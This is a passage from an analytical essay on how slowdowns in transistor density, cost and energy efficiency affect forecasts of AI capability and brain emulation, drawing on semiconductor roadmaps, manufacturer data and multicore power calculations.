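To return to the original trend, computing power has to grow faster than it did before the slowdown. The time needed to catch up is the number of missing doublings divided by (1/T2 − 1/T0), where T2 is the doubling time during the recovery and T0 is the original doubling time. For example, ten years at three-year doubling followed by ten years at eighteen-month doubling produce ten doublings, the same number as twenty years at two-year doubling.

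Full recovery can take much longer than the slowdown. In the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 roadmap, the decade time of price-performance (the time it takes to improve tenfold) rose from about 4.4 years to 8.7 in the 1970s and 1980s, then fell to 3.5. The formulas work equally well with decade times. If the slow period lasted twenty years, it left price-performance about ten years behind the earlier trend, and the faster growth would have needed about 38 years to catch up.

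The lag is smaller when the slowdown affects only one source of growth. The total computing power of leading AI supercomputers, for example, has doubled about every nine months, with half of the doublings coming from faster chips and half from more chips. If speed per chip had doubled only every three years for ten years, while the number of chips kept growing as before, total computing power would have fallen short by the same factor of 10. But a total that doubles every nine months grows tenfold in 2.5 years, so the lag would have been 2.5 years instead of five.

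### Comparing the lag with a thousandfold uncertainty

Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, or almost exactly ten doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, it reaches the higher estimate 20 years after the lower one. Slowing to a three-year doubling time for ten years delays both dates by 3.3 years, a sixth of the gap between them. If the normal doubling time is eighteen months, the gap is 15 years and the same slowdown delays both dates by five years, a third of the gap.

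The next table applies both kinds of slowdown to Bostrom's forecast, which used an eighteen-month doubling time. It assumes that the doubling time lengthened to three years at the end of 1997, just after the date of the machine he extrapolated from. All dates refer to the start of the year.

| Requirement (operations per second) | No slowdown | Ten-year slowdown | Permanent slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
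| 10^14 | 2007 | 2012 | 2016 |
| 10^17 | 2022 | 2027 | 2046 |
| Years between the two dates | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The temporary slowdown delays every date in the range by five years but leaves the range as wide as before. Bostrom considered an error of this size unimportant when it came from the brain estimate. He mentioned in a note that simulating neurons in steps of one millisecond instead of ten would raise his upper estimate tenfold, which would "merely add three to five years" to the date. Ten years of three-year doubling also makes a tenfold difference, leaving computing power at a tenth of what eighteen-month doubling would have produced. A forecaster whose estimate of the required computing power is uncertain by a factor of a thousand therefore gains little from knowing whether such a slowdown will occur.

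Unlike a temporary slowdown, a permanent one widens the range of dates produced by uncertainty about the requirement. Each factor of ten in the requirement adds five years at eighteen-month doubling but ten years at three-year doubling. The lower date in the table slips by 9 years and the higher one by 24. The second delay is larger than the original gap between the two dates, so the growth rate matters at least as much as the brain estimate.

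### Slowdowns in current AI forecasts

Many recent forecasts extrapolate what AI models can do and use computing power to explain the trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do the software tasks that the models complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

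Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how slower growth in computing power would affect this trend. They assume that the time horizon depends on the product of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also require computation, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If the time horizon is also a power of that product of computation and efficiency, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

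Whitfill and colleagues tested the power-law assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. On a log-log plot, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training computation over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of computation, and the team does not consider the evidence decisive.

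If their assumptions hold, the lag formula applies directly to AI abilities, because it uses only the ratio of the two doubling times. Suppose the doubling time of computing power becomes one and a half times as long for ten years, rising from two years to three. The doubling time of the time horizon would then rise from 7 months to 10.5, and both computing power and the time horizon would end up 3.3 years behind.

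Whitfill and colleagues calculate the effect of a permanent slowdown. They take OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing, which implies slower growth from about 2028, and assume that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Under that assumption, models can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a harder target, the delay is seven years. When they allow for the flattening in their data, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

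These delays depend on the assumption that computation, not research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. Including human researchers changes little. Halving the growth of computing power would then reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could increase the supply of labour much faster than hiring does. The delays would be too long if AI kept accelerating its own software progress without more hardware, a case that Whitfill and colleagues exclude.

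Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a slowdown that gets worse as projects grow. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, and expects investors to wait for results from one stage before paying for the next. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Because the doubling time keeps lengthening, a distant target slips further than it would under a permanent slowdown to a fixed rate.

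### Levelling off in a Monte Carlo model

A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts how often each outcome occurs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used this method to estimate when whole brain emulation might arrive. He generated 100,000 scenarios, each with a random budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a random level of detail for the emulation, which determines the computing requirement. He also drew random dates for the necessary progress in brain scanning and neuroscience. In each scenario, emulation arrives once affordable hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

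For the hardware, Sandberg resampled historical data on price-performance and fitted each sample with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, because he reasoned that physical limits must slow growth at some point. This is an extreme kind of permanent slowdown, since the doubling time lengthens without limit. He ran the model with two datasets, one from Koh and Magee and the other from the economist William Nordhaus, and also tried a pure exponential curve. The table gives the dates for scenarios in which emulation eventually arrives.

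| Price-performance curve | Earliest quarter arrive by | Median | Three quarters arrive by | Hardware never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, Koh and Magee data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Sigmoid, Nordhaus data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | none |

The sigmoid curves give a median date about 50 years earlier than the exponential one, even though they level off. Sandberg explains that the exponential follows the slow long-term average, while the sigmoid can follow the faster growth after 2000 before it flattens. Because the model does not keep the current growth rate the same in both fits, comparing them does not isolate the effect of levelling off.

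The effect of levelling off appears mainly in the last column. With the Nordhaus data, long-run hardware is much worse and hardware alone prevents emulation in half of the scenarios, yet the median date is five years earlier. This is because the scenarios with the slowest hardware never succeed, so they drop out of the median instead of delaying it. Counting all scenarios, the median for the Koh and Magee data is between 2064 and 2080. The Nordhaus data have no median date, because fewer than half of the scenarios succeed.

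Sandberg did not model a temporary slowdown, but his results allow a rough estimate of its effect. Hardware is the last component to arrive in 56% of the successful scenarios based on the Koh and Magee data. If every hardware date moved 3.3 years later, emulation would be delayed by 3.3 years in those scenarios and by less, or not at all, in the others. The average delay would therefore be between 1.9 and 3.3 years. That is small compared with the 27 years between the quartiles, which rest largely on Sandberg's guesses about scanning and neuroscience.

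### How long it takes to detect a slowdown

Growth varies from year to year, so a few slow years do not prove that the trend has changed. Suppose that the old doubling time was exactly two years, or 0.5 doublings a year, and that the new one is three years, or 0.33. Suppose also that growth in any single year differs from its average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. After N years, the standard error of the measured average (its typical error) is 0.3/√N. A common test requires the difference between the two rates, one sixth of a doubling, to be at least two standard errors. With σ as the yearly noise, the number of years needed is

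N = (2σ / (1/T0 − 1/T1))²

which gives 13 years. A ten-year slowdown would usually be over before a forecaster could detect it this way. Even 13 years give only an even chance of success, because the measured difference will be smaller than the true one about half the time. For an 80% chance, the forecaster needs 26 years.

The noise figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but Farmer and Lafond measured values for hardware prices that can replace it. Converted from natural logarithms to doublings, the yearly noise is 0.35 for transistor prices and 0.55 for prices of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

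| Yearly noise in doublings | Years to tell 18 months from 3 years | Years to tell 2 years from 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (assumed) | 3 | 13 |
| 0.35 (transistor prices) | 4 | 17 |
| 0.55 (DRAM prices) | 11 | 43 |

Shortages and competition also affect prices, so these figures are better for forecasting price-performance than transistor density. Detection is much easier from a fast baseline, as the difference between the columns shows. Doubling the difference between the two yearly rates cuts the waiting time to a quarter.

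The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the old rate exactly, but that rate is estimated from a limited record and has its own standard error. With the noise in transistor prices and 37 earlier yearly changes, allowing for this error raises the wait from 17 years to 32. If the earlier record covers 17 years or less, no amount of later data is enough to pass the test.

The 17-year figure also assumes that each year's noise is independent of the last. When fast and slow years come in runs, they take longer to average out. With the modest persistence that Farmer and Lafond estimated for transistor prices, the wait grows from 17 years to 23. With the much stronger persistence (a θ of 0.63) that they needed to explain the forecast errors across all 53 of their technologies, it grows to 32 years.

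Burg and Ausubel found even stronger runs in the transistor density of Intel's processors. In each of six successive waves, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for at least three. A model with six waves fits their data better than steady exponential growth, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The three-year minimum is partly a result of their method, which searched for stretches of several flat years. Still, someone who began measuring at the top of a wave could easily have mistaken an ordinary flat period for the end of the trend.

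AI chips had a similar flat period before mid-2024. Their price-performance was then growing at a rate that would take 12 years to double it, compared with 1.7 years in Epoch AI's fit to all of 2023–2025. The flat period was mostly a gap between product generations. Quarterly spending on Nvidia's new GB200 and GB300 chips rose from $7.7 billion at the end of 2024 to $47.5 billion a year later. Three years of data are still a weak basis for a trend. Farmer and Lafond's method, which estimates growth from only the first and last observations, gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for 2023–2025.

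Two-year and three-year doubling could be told apart much sooner if deviations from the trend were temporary. Six yearly readings would be enough if each year's level differed from a fixed trend line by a random 0.3 doublings and the differences did not accumulate. But this model assumes from the start that growth makes up for every bad year. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts were more accurate on average when they let the shocks accumulate, as the 13-year calculation does.

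Temporary and permanent slowdowns produce the same data until growth recovers, so even perfect measurements could not distinguish them before then. After ten years at three-year doubling, a target ten doublings away will take another 20 years if two-year doubling returns and 30 if it does not. This 10-year difference is three times the lag that the slow decade has already caused. To choose between the two dates, a forecaster needs to know why growth slowed and whether the cause will go away.

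## Whether transistor doubling has slowed, and for how long

Transistor density on the most advanced logic chips doubled about every two years until 2014. Since then, doubling has taken three years or more, and even longer for the latest generations. Chip makers partly predicted this slowdown in their planning documents, the source of the often-repeated claim that Moore's law would slow to a three-year doubling after 2013.

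Those documents are the editions of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States published jointly from 1999 to 2015. Each edition set targets for the following fifteen years. The work involved 839 experts in 2001 and 1,288 in 2005, just over half of them from chip makers.

### Why a three-year cycle means a three-year doubling

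The roadmaps measure progress mainly by half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel wires. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) defines a new process generation as a reduction of the half-pitch to about 0.7 times its previous value, or exactly half over two generations. The time from one generation to the next is called a cycle. Shrinking both sides of a transistor to 0.71 times their length halves its area, so each generation doubles the density, and with a three-year cycle, density doubles every three years.

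| Length of cycle | Yearly change in half-pitch | Yearly change in density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −15.9% | +41% |
| 2.5 years | −12.9% | +32% |
| 3 years | −10.9% | +26% |
| 4 years | −8.3% | +19% |

This rule assumes that circuit layouts stay the same. If designers fit a memory cell or logic gate into less space at the same half-pitch, density rises faster than the cycle implies. The number of transistors per chip can rise even faster than density, because manufacturers can also make chips larger.

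According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005), DRAM makers introduced a new generation every three years from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. Each generation held four times as many bits per chip as the last. Finer circuit lines doubled the number of bits, and better cell designs and larger chips together doubled it again.

For processors, growth in chip area can account for the whole gap between the three-year cycle and the two-year doubling of Moore's law. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) reports that the area of leading chips, when first presented, doubled every six years. Density contributes a third of a doubling per year and area a sixth, which together make half a doubling per year, or one doubling every two years. A three-year cycle was therefore normal in the industry for two decades, and nobody at the time described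 it as a slowdown.

### What three editions of the roadmap projected

The committee that edited the roadmap set a separate schedule for each type of chip. The table gives the length of each cycle and the year it was due to change. Flash memory keeps its data without power, and gate length is the length of the part of a transistor that switches the current.

| Dimension | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2011 edition |
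|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch | 3 years from 2001 | 3 years from 2004 | 3 years from 2009 |
| Microprocessor half-pitch | level with DRAM by 2004, then 3 years | 2.5 years until 2010, then 3 | 2 years until 2013, then 3 |
| Flash half-pitch | not tracked | 2 years until 2006, then 3 | 4 years from 2010 to 2020, 3 years until 2022, then no change |
| Microprocessor gate length | 2 years until 2005, then 3 | 2 years until 2005, then 3 | 3.8 years from 2009 |

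For DRAM and microprocessors, each edition projects that the three-year cycle will last until the end of its period (2016, 2020 and 2026 respectively). None projects a temporary slowdown, so a forecaster who assumes that two-year doubling will return after a slow decade needs other evidence.

The committee kept postponing the date when it expected the slower cycle to start. In 2001 it expected two-year DRAM cycles to end at once, but manufacturers completed another, going from 130 nanometres in 2002 to 90 nanometres in 2004. The committee knew that its numbers had this weakness. Companies used them as targets to beat, and the 2005 edition of the ITRS calls the roadmap "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should concentrate. Red cells in its tables mark targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing.

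Some differences between editions arise because they date the same generation differently. The 2005 edition dates 90-nanometre DRAM to 2004, while the 2011 edition, after further surveys of manufacturers, dates it to 2005. Both date 180-nanometre DRAM, two generations earlier, to 2000. Those two generations therefore took four years according to the 2005 edition and five according to the 2011 edition, so the average cycle is two years in the first and two and a half in the second.

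The ITRS defined Moore's law in 2001 as a doubling of components per chip every 18 months, but in 2005 as a doubling every 24 months. If the number of components doubles every three years, the shortfall in doublings per year is twice as large under the 2001 definition (1/3) as under the 2005 one (1/6).

### The claim about 2013

In the 2011 edition of the ITRS, the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubles every two years until 2013 and every three years after that. But these rates are targets for one type of chip, and they depend on two assumptions in the committee's model.

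The model assumes that chips stop growing. It holds high-performance microprocessors at 260 square millimetres and cheaper ones at 140, because customers would not pay for larger chips. It also assumes that designers find no more space to save in the layout of memory cells and logic gates. Finer lines are then the only way to fit more transistors on a chip, so the number per chip has to follow the three-year cycle.

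Under the first assumption, manufacturers could still make larger chips. Their printing equipment could expose up to 858 square millimetres at once, 3.3 times the area of the high-performance chip in the model. If the number of transistors doubles every three years instead of every two, it is lower by a factor of 3.2 after ten years. Manufacturers could therefore have kept up the two-year doubling for about ten years by enlarging chips to the equipment's limit, provided that buyers accepted the cost, but they could not have enlarged them further after that.

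The claim is wrong for memory. The 2011 edition already puts DRAM on a three-year cycle from 2009 and flash on a four-year cycle from 2010.

### What manufacturers shipped

Wire spacing shrank more slowly after 2013 than the roadmap projected. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), which succeeded the ITRS, dates logic chips with a minimum wire pitch of 36 nanometres to 2020. Intel had reached the same pitch in volume a few months earlier. That pitch is equivalent to a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, which the 2011 edition of the ITRS had scheduled for 2016 and the 2005 edition for 2018. The 2005 projection was closer because the committee in 2011, relying on recent progress, had projected that the two-year cycle would continue for several more years.

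Density held up better than wire spacing, as Intel's record shows. The figures below are Intel's own weighted averages for two common logic circuits, so they describe the densest parts of a chip, not the whole chip. The last column is calculated from the dates and densities.

| Intel process | Volume sales began | Million transistors per mm² | Doubling time since previous process |
|---|---|---|---|
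| 45 nm | November 2007 | 3.3 | |
| 32 nm | January 2010 | 7.5 | 1.8 years |
| 22 nm | April 2012 | 15.3 | 2.2 years |
| 14 nm | autumn 2014 | 37.5 | 1.9 years |
| 10 nm | autumn 2019 | 100.8 | 3.4 years |

Intel had planned to start making 14-nanometre chips at the end of 2013, but too many had defects, and buyers got the first ones in the autumn of 2014. Transistor density still kept to its trend of doubling every two years, because the new process was about 2.5 times as dense as the old one.

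In July 2015, Intel postponed its 10-nanometre process from 2016 to the second half of 2017. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that new generations were now coming closer to every two and a half years than every two. One laptop chip appeared in small numbers in May 2018, and volume sales began in the autumn of 2019. The process was 2.7 times as dense as its predecessor but took five years to follow it, which is equivalent to density doubling about every three and a half years.

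Better layouts accounted for a good part of that factor. Between the two processes, Intel reduced the minimum wire pitch from 52 to 36 nanometres and the distance between transistor gates from 70 to 54. Together, these reductions increased density by a factor of about 1.9. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from logic circuits that needed fewer wires and less empty space at their edges. The 2011 model was built on the assumption that this kind of saving was over. Measured by wire pitch alone, the cycle between the two processes was about 4.6 years.

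Intel's troubles were partly specific to Intel, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC overtook it in the meantime. TSMC's 7-nanometre process reached phones in the autumn of 2018 with about 91 million transistors per square millimetre on a comparable measure. TSMC reports that logic density then rose about 1.8-fold with its 5-nanometre process in 2020 and a further 1.7-fold with its 3-nanometre process in 2023. From Intel's 14-nanometre process in 2014 to TSMC's 3-nanometre process nine years later, the best available logic density rose about 7.4-fold, a doubling every 3.1 years. This rate is very close to the ITRS projection for the years after 2013, but it slightly overstates the overall gain because manufacturers announce the figure for the circuits that shrink best.

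### Memory cells and the newest generations

Most processors also contain a large amount of SRAM, a fast memory that normally uses six transistors per bit. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's smallest cell measured 0.027 square micrometres in the 7-nanometre process, 0.021 in the 5-nanometre process, and 0.021 again in N3E, the version of the 3-nanometre process that most customers use. At that pace, memory density takes well over a decade to double.

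A chip's overall density rises more slowly than the density of its logic if its memory and analogue circuits don't shrink as much. For example, if logic takes up half of a chip and becomes 1.6 times as dense, as TSMC announced for N3E, while the memory and analogue circuits in the other half don't shrink, the chip needs 0.5/1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81 of its former area, so its density rises only 1.23-fold.

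The three leading manufacturers all brought a new generation into mass production around the turn of 2026.

- TSMC gives its 2-nanometre process, N2, at least 15% more density than N3E for a chip with a typical mixture of circuits. Its memory arrays are about a tenth denser.
- Intel gives its 18A process up to 30% more density than Intel 3, the process before it. The smallest memory cell shrank from 0.024 to 0.021 square micrometres, a gain of 14%.
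- Samsung announced a reduction of only 5% in area for its 2-nanometre process compared with its 3-nanometre one.

None of these comes close to a doubling. N2 entered production about two years after N3E, and a 15% gain every two years amounts to a doubling every ten years. TSMC has announced a further gain of about 20% in logic density for its A14 process, planned for 2028, but that rate of improvement would be no faster. The new generations mainly reduce power use. TSMC expects N2 to use 25 to 30% less power than N3E at the same speed.

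### Why observers disagree

Informed people disagree about whether transistor doubling has slowed. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, writes that transistor density now takes more than three years to double. Two years earlier, IEEE's roadmap listed "Moore's Law continues unabated" among its industry highlights, with a chart but no further argument.

Zhang doesn't show how he arrived at more than three years, but the figure agrees with the manufacturers' densities. His proposed replacement for Moore's law does not agree with it. He fits the logarithm of density with the curve

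y = a × x / ln x + b

where x is the number of years since 1943. The growth rate is the slope of this curve, a × (ln x − 1)/(ln x)². The constant a cancels when two years are compared, so the curve's shape alone determines how much growth can slow. The slope is 0.205 × a in 1975 and 0.176 × a in 2022, which means that the doubling time lengthens by only 16%. If it was two years in 1975, it would be 2.3 years in 2022. Zhang derives the formula as an approximation to another function, the logarithmic integral, which bends slightly more and gives 2.5 years. Neither curve can go from two years to more than three. Zhang is right that a constant doubling time no longer fits, but a smooth curve that has been bending since the 1940s misses a change that happened mostly after 2014.

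Zhang also compares his density figure with the doubling times in Moore's forecasts, which were for components per chip. He considers density the more meaningful measure, and it is for judging manufacturing progress, but some of the slowdown in his comparison comes from the switch from components per chip to density.

The names of process generations cause more confusion. A name such as "90 nanometres" once referred to a chip's half-pitch, but when logic manufacturers announced 90-nanometre production in 2003, their chips had a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nanometres. The ITRS committee stopped using the term "node" in 2005 because companies were using it in so many ways. By 2020, according to IEEE, manufacturers were selling chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres as "5 nanometres".

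Between 2003 and 2020, the number in the node names fell from 90 to 5. That 18-fold reduction would amount to 8.3 generations at a factor of 0.71 each, or one every two years, in line with Moore's law. The actual half-pitch fell from about 115 to 18 nanometres over the same period, which is 5.3 generations, or one every 3.2 years.

Process names are also unreliable for comparing companies. Intel's 10-nanometre process was slightly denser than TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and in 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of it "Intel 7" without shrinking anything.

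The third source of disagreement is what people count. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 was a single chip of 610 square millimetres with 15.3 billion transistors. Its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, split between two chips in one package. Each of these chips can be at most 858 square millimetres, the largest area the printing equipment can expose, and that limit is enough for a rough comparison even without a published size.

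| Transistors counted per | P100 (2016) | B200 (2024) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| package | 15.3 billion | 208 billion | 2.1 years |
| chip | 15.3 billion | 104 billion | 2.9 years |
| square millimetre | 25 million | at least 121 million | at most 3.5 years |

The same two products support the claim that Moore's law is intact if transistors are counted per package, and the claim that doubling now takes about three years if they are counted per piece of silicon. The package count includes a second piece of silicon that the buyer has to pay for and supply with power. It is a legitimate measure of what a customer gets in one unit, but a poor measure of progress in making transistors.

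The measured rate of doubling also depends on which chips are compared. TSMC's 3-nanometre process increased transistor density much more for processors made mostly of logic than for those with a large on-chip memory. A trend based on the chip with the most transistors each year also includes growth from larger chips and from putting several chips in one package.

### Cost per transistor

Moore's original argument was about cost, and denser chips only make transistors cheaper if the cost of the silicon rises more slowly than the density. Chips are made on slices of silicon called wafers, and processing a wafer has become more expensive with every generation as the number of steps has grown.

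For most of its history, the industry reduced the cost of a transistor or a bit of memory by 25 to 29% a year, according to the 2005 and 2011 editions of the ITRS. *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), by the economist Kenneth Flamm, gives a similar range of 20 to 30% and reviews evidence that costs have been falling more slowly. A fall of 29% a year halves the cost every two years, so the cost of a transistor once halved about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip doubled.

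By 2015 the industry no longer planned for this. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), a chapter of the roadmap's last edition, sets targets for a new generation "every 2-3 years". Each should halve the area of a circuit while raising the cost of a wafer by less than 25%. At that 25% limit, a circuit would cost 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 times as much as before. The cost per transistor would then halve every 2.9 years if a generation takes two years, or every 4.4 years if it takes three.

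The cost of a transistor would therefore have fallen more slowly than before even if every density target had been met on time. The newest generations come nowhere near halving the area of a transistor, which makes the cost trend worse. If density rises by 15% and the cost of a wafer rises by more than 15%, each transistor is more expensive than in the previous generation. Some customers still pay the higher price because the new transistors use less power.

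This slowdown matters more to a forecast of affordable computing than the slowdown in density. But price-performance need not slow at the same rate, because designers can get more arithmetic out of each transistor, and the price of a chip also includes its maker's profit.

### Energy efficiency

The number of computations a machine performs per unit of energy has its own trend, known as Koomey's law after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Zhang reports that Koomey and his colleagues originally found that this number doubled every 1.52 to 1.57 years, and later lengthened the doubling time to 2.6 years. The longer figure describes the period after about 2000. Over ten years, efficiency improves 83-fold if it doubles every 1.57 years, but only 14-fold if it doubles every 2.6 years.

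The end of Dennard scaling slowed efficiency gains, but transistor density kept doubling every two years for roughly another decade, so a forecaster who looked only at transistor counts would have missed the change.

Efficiency also determines how many of the additional transistors can run at once. The ITRS noted in 2015 that the number of logic gates on a phone processor was doubling with each generation while the available battery power stayed the same. Voltage was no longer falling enough to make up the difference, so designers had to leave a growing share of the gates idle at any moment.

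Zhang considers the data behind the original law thin, with only about 20 machines from 1980 to 2010. He also points out that the law could not have held forever. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, and ordinary computers would have reached it around 2050 at the original rate. That leaves about 25 doublings after 2010, which would last until the mid-2070s at 2.6 years each. The slower rate is therefore not a sign that computers are already close to this limit.

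### Whether any of these slowdowns was temporary

The three-year cycle ended once before, in the second half of the 1990s, when companies shortened it to between two and two and a half years. According to the 2005 edition of the ITRS, quadrupling the bits on each memory chip had made the chips too large to be profitable, so manufacturers introduced finer lines sooner to shrink them. Finer lines were achievable then, and they only had to change the schedule. Since 2014, manufacturers have had difficulty making finer lines at all.

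Intel's 10-nanometre process was difficult partly because it used light with a wavelength far longer than the features it had to print. Intel had to build up the finest patterns in several passes, each of which could introduce errors. Extreme ultraviolet lithography has since removed this problem by using a much shorter wavelength, which requires fewer passes. According to IEEE, systematic investment in the technology began in 1997 and it entered mass production in 2019. If the old printing method had been the only obstacle, two-year doubling should then have resumed.

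TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the first to use extreme ultraviolet lithography widely, nearly kept up the traditional two-year doubling, increasing logic density at a rate equivalent to doubling every 2.4 years. The doubling time rose to 3.9 years with the 3-nanometre process and has lengthened since. Memory cells hardly shrank after the 5-nanometre process.

Flash memory is the best example of an industry getting around a slowdown. In 2011 the ITRS expected flash cells to stop shrinking at 8 nanometres in 2022, because smaller ones would no longer hold their data. It also expected manufacturers to start stacking cells in 2016, with 8 layers at first and 128 by 2026. Manufacturers started in 2014 and had reached 128 layers by 2020. The stacked cells are larger than the ones they replaced, but each square millimetre holds far more bits.

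Processor transistors cannot be stacked in layers as easily as flash memory cells. A flash cell is idle nearly all the time, while the transistors in a processor switch billions of times a second, and a second layer would add its heat to the same area. Manufacturers have built stacked logic transistors in the laboratory, but no stacked process has restored the density trend in mass production.

Neither transistor cost nor energy efficiency has returned to its earlier trend for long. In the eleven years from Intel's 14-nanometre process to TSMC's N2, the best available logic density doubled about three times, compared with five and a half times if it had doubled every two years. It is now roughly a sixth of what that trend would have produced, and would remain about five years behind even if two-year doubling resumed at once and never slowed again.

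## Why several processors can replace one faster processor

When transistor density falls behind its old trend, buyers can still get the missing computing power by using more chips.

In 1997, Bostrom thought that because the brain does many things at once, it would be enough to produce "a great number of moderately fast processors" and connect them, either in one box or over a fast local network. His example in 2000, IBM's Blue Gene, was a machine of this kind. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that parallelism can still raise performance if miniaturisation stalls. Computing power per dollar would also keep growing, though more slowly, because prices fall when manufacturers sell many units of the same chip.

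As a reply to the claim that slower transistor doubling delays AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI depends on total computing power, not on the speed of any one processor.
2. Builders can add processors when they cannot make each one faster.
3. The work divides among the processors.
4. Someone will pay for them.

Bostrom's forecast gives the required computing power as a total number of operations per second, which is the right measure only to the extent that the work can be divided among processors. Bostrom assumes that it can. Whether builders can add processors is an engineering question that depends on how many they need, how much power a chip can use and what the processors have to compute.

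### How many more processors a slowdown requires

Total computing power is the number of processors times the speed of each, so their doublings per year add up. Suppose that total computing power used to double every T0 years with a fixed number of processors, and that the speed of each processor now doubles only every T1 years. To keep the total on its old trend, the number of processors must double every TN years, where

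1/TN = 1/T0 − 1/T1

If the doubling time lengthens from two years to three, the right-hand side is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The number of processors must then double every six years, or grow by 12% a year. The table also includes a doubling time of ten years, the pace at which density is doubling in the newest process generations.

| Old doubling time | New doubling time | Number of processors must double every | Increase needed over ten years |
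|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 1.5 years | 102-fold |
| 18 months | 3 years | 3 years | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 3 years | 6 years | 3.2-fold |
| 2 years | 10 years | 2.5 years | 16-fold |

If the slowdown is temporary, builders can stop adding processors once the old growth rate returns, but they can't go back to the old number. If doubling takes three years instead of two for a decade, every later machine needs 3.2 times as many processors as it otherwise would. If the slowdown is permanent, the number has to keep growing, and after thirty years it is 32 times as large as it would have been without the slowdown.

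Many builders were already adding processors before any slowdown. In leading AI supercomputers, the number of chips has doubled about every eighteen months. If the doubling time for the speed of each chip lengthened from eighteen months to three years, the number of chips would have to double every year to keep total computing power doubling every nine months.

A modern chip contains many processors, called cores, each made of transistors. While transistor counts were still doubling every two years, designers could use the new transistors for additional cores. But if the number of transistors on a chip doubles only every three years, so does the number of cores of a given design that fit on it. Adding cores to a chip therefore can't make up for the slowdown. To make up the difference, builders need more silicon, in the form of larger chips, several chips in one package or more packages.

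### Why slower cores do more work per watt

The power that a chip uses for switching is

P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance of its circuits, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the share of the circuits that switch in an average clock cycle. A transistor needs a higher voltage to switch faster, so designers who accept a lower frequency can also lower the voltage. If they reduce both to 80%, power falls to 0.8³, or 51%. Two such cores together use 1.02 times as much power as one core at full speed (2 × 0.512) and do 1.6 times as much work (2 × 0.8), provided that the work can be split between them.

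The same calculation works for any number of cores. If n cores share the power that one core uses at full speed, each can run at n^(−1/3) times full speed, and together they do n^(2/3) times as much work. Eight cores at half speed would do four times the work of one core at full speed for the same power.

All of this gain comes from the lower voltage. Two cores at half the frequency and the original voltage would use the same power as one fast core and do the same amount of work. Designers can't keep lowering the voltage, because as it approaches the threshold at which transistors turn on, each further reduction slows the transistors more than the last. Leakage also limits the gain, since every core leaks current for as long as it has power. The eight slow cores also take up eight times the silicon area of one fast core to do four times the work.

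A separate reason to prefer several small cores to one large one is that adding transistors to a core brings quickly diminishing gains in speed. Designers can use the extra transistors, for example, to start several instructions at once or to guess which instruction will come next. According to Pollack's rule, a core's speed rises only with the square root of its area, so doubling the area makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Two cores of the original size would do twice the work in the same area. Dividing a fixed area into four equal cores instead of using it for one halves the speed of each but doubles their combined speed. Engineers trace the rule to *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*, a 1999 talk by Fred Pollack, then the director of Intel's microprocessor research laboratories.

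Data on real processors show a smaller gain. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, collected figures for 20 Intel and AMD processors of the 45-nanometre generation. They fitted curves to the best designs, meaning those with the lowest power or the smallest area for a given speed:

P(q) = 0.0002q³ + 0.0009q² + 0.3859q − 0.0301

A(q) = 0.0152q² + 0.0265q + 7.4393

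A fast core that scores 36 on a standard speed test needs about 24 watts and 28 square millimetres. A core with half that score needs about 8 watts and 13 square millimetres. Three of the slower cores therefore do 1.5 times the work of the fast one for about the same power, but take up 37% more area. The gain is well below what it would be if power rose with the cube of frequency, because more than half of the fast core's power rises only in proportion to speed.

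### How chips came to have many cores

Under Dennard scaling, designers could use each process generation to double a core's speed at constant power, according to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*. They could make the core do 1.4 times as much work per clock cycle and run the clock 1.4 times as fast.

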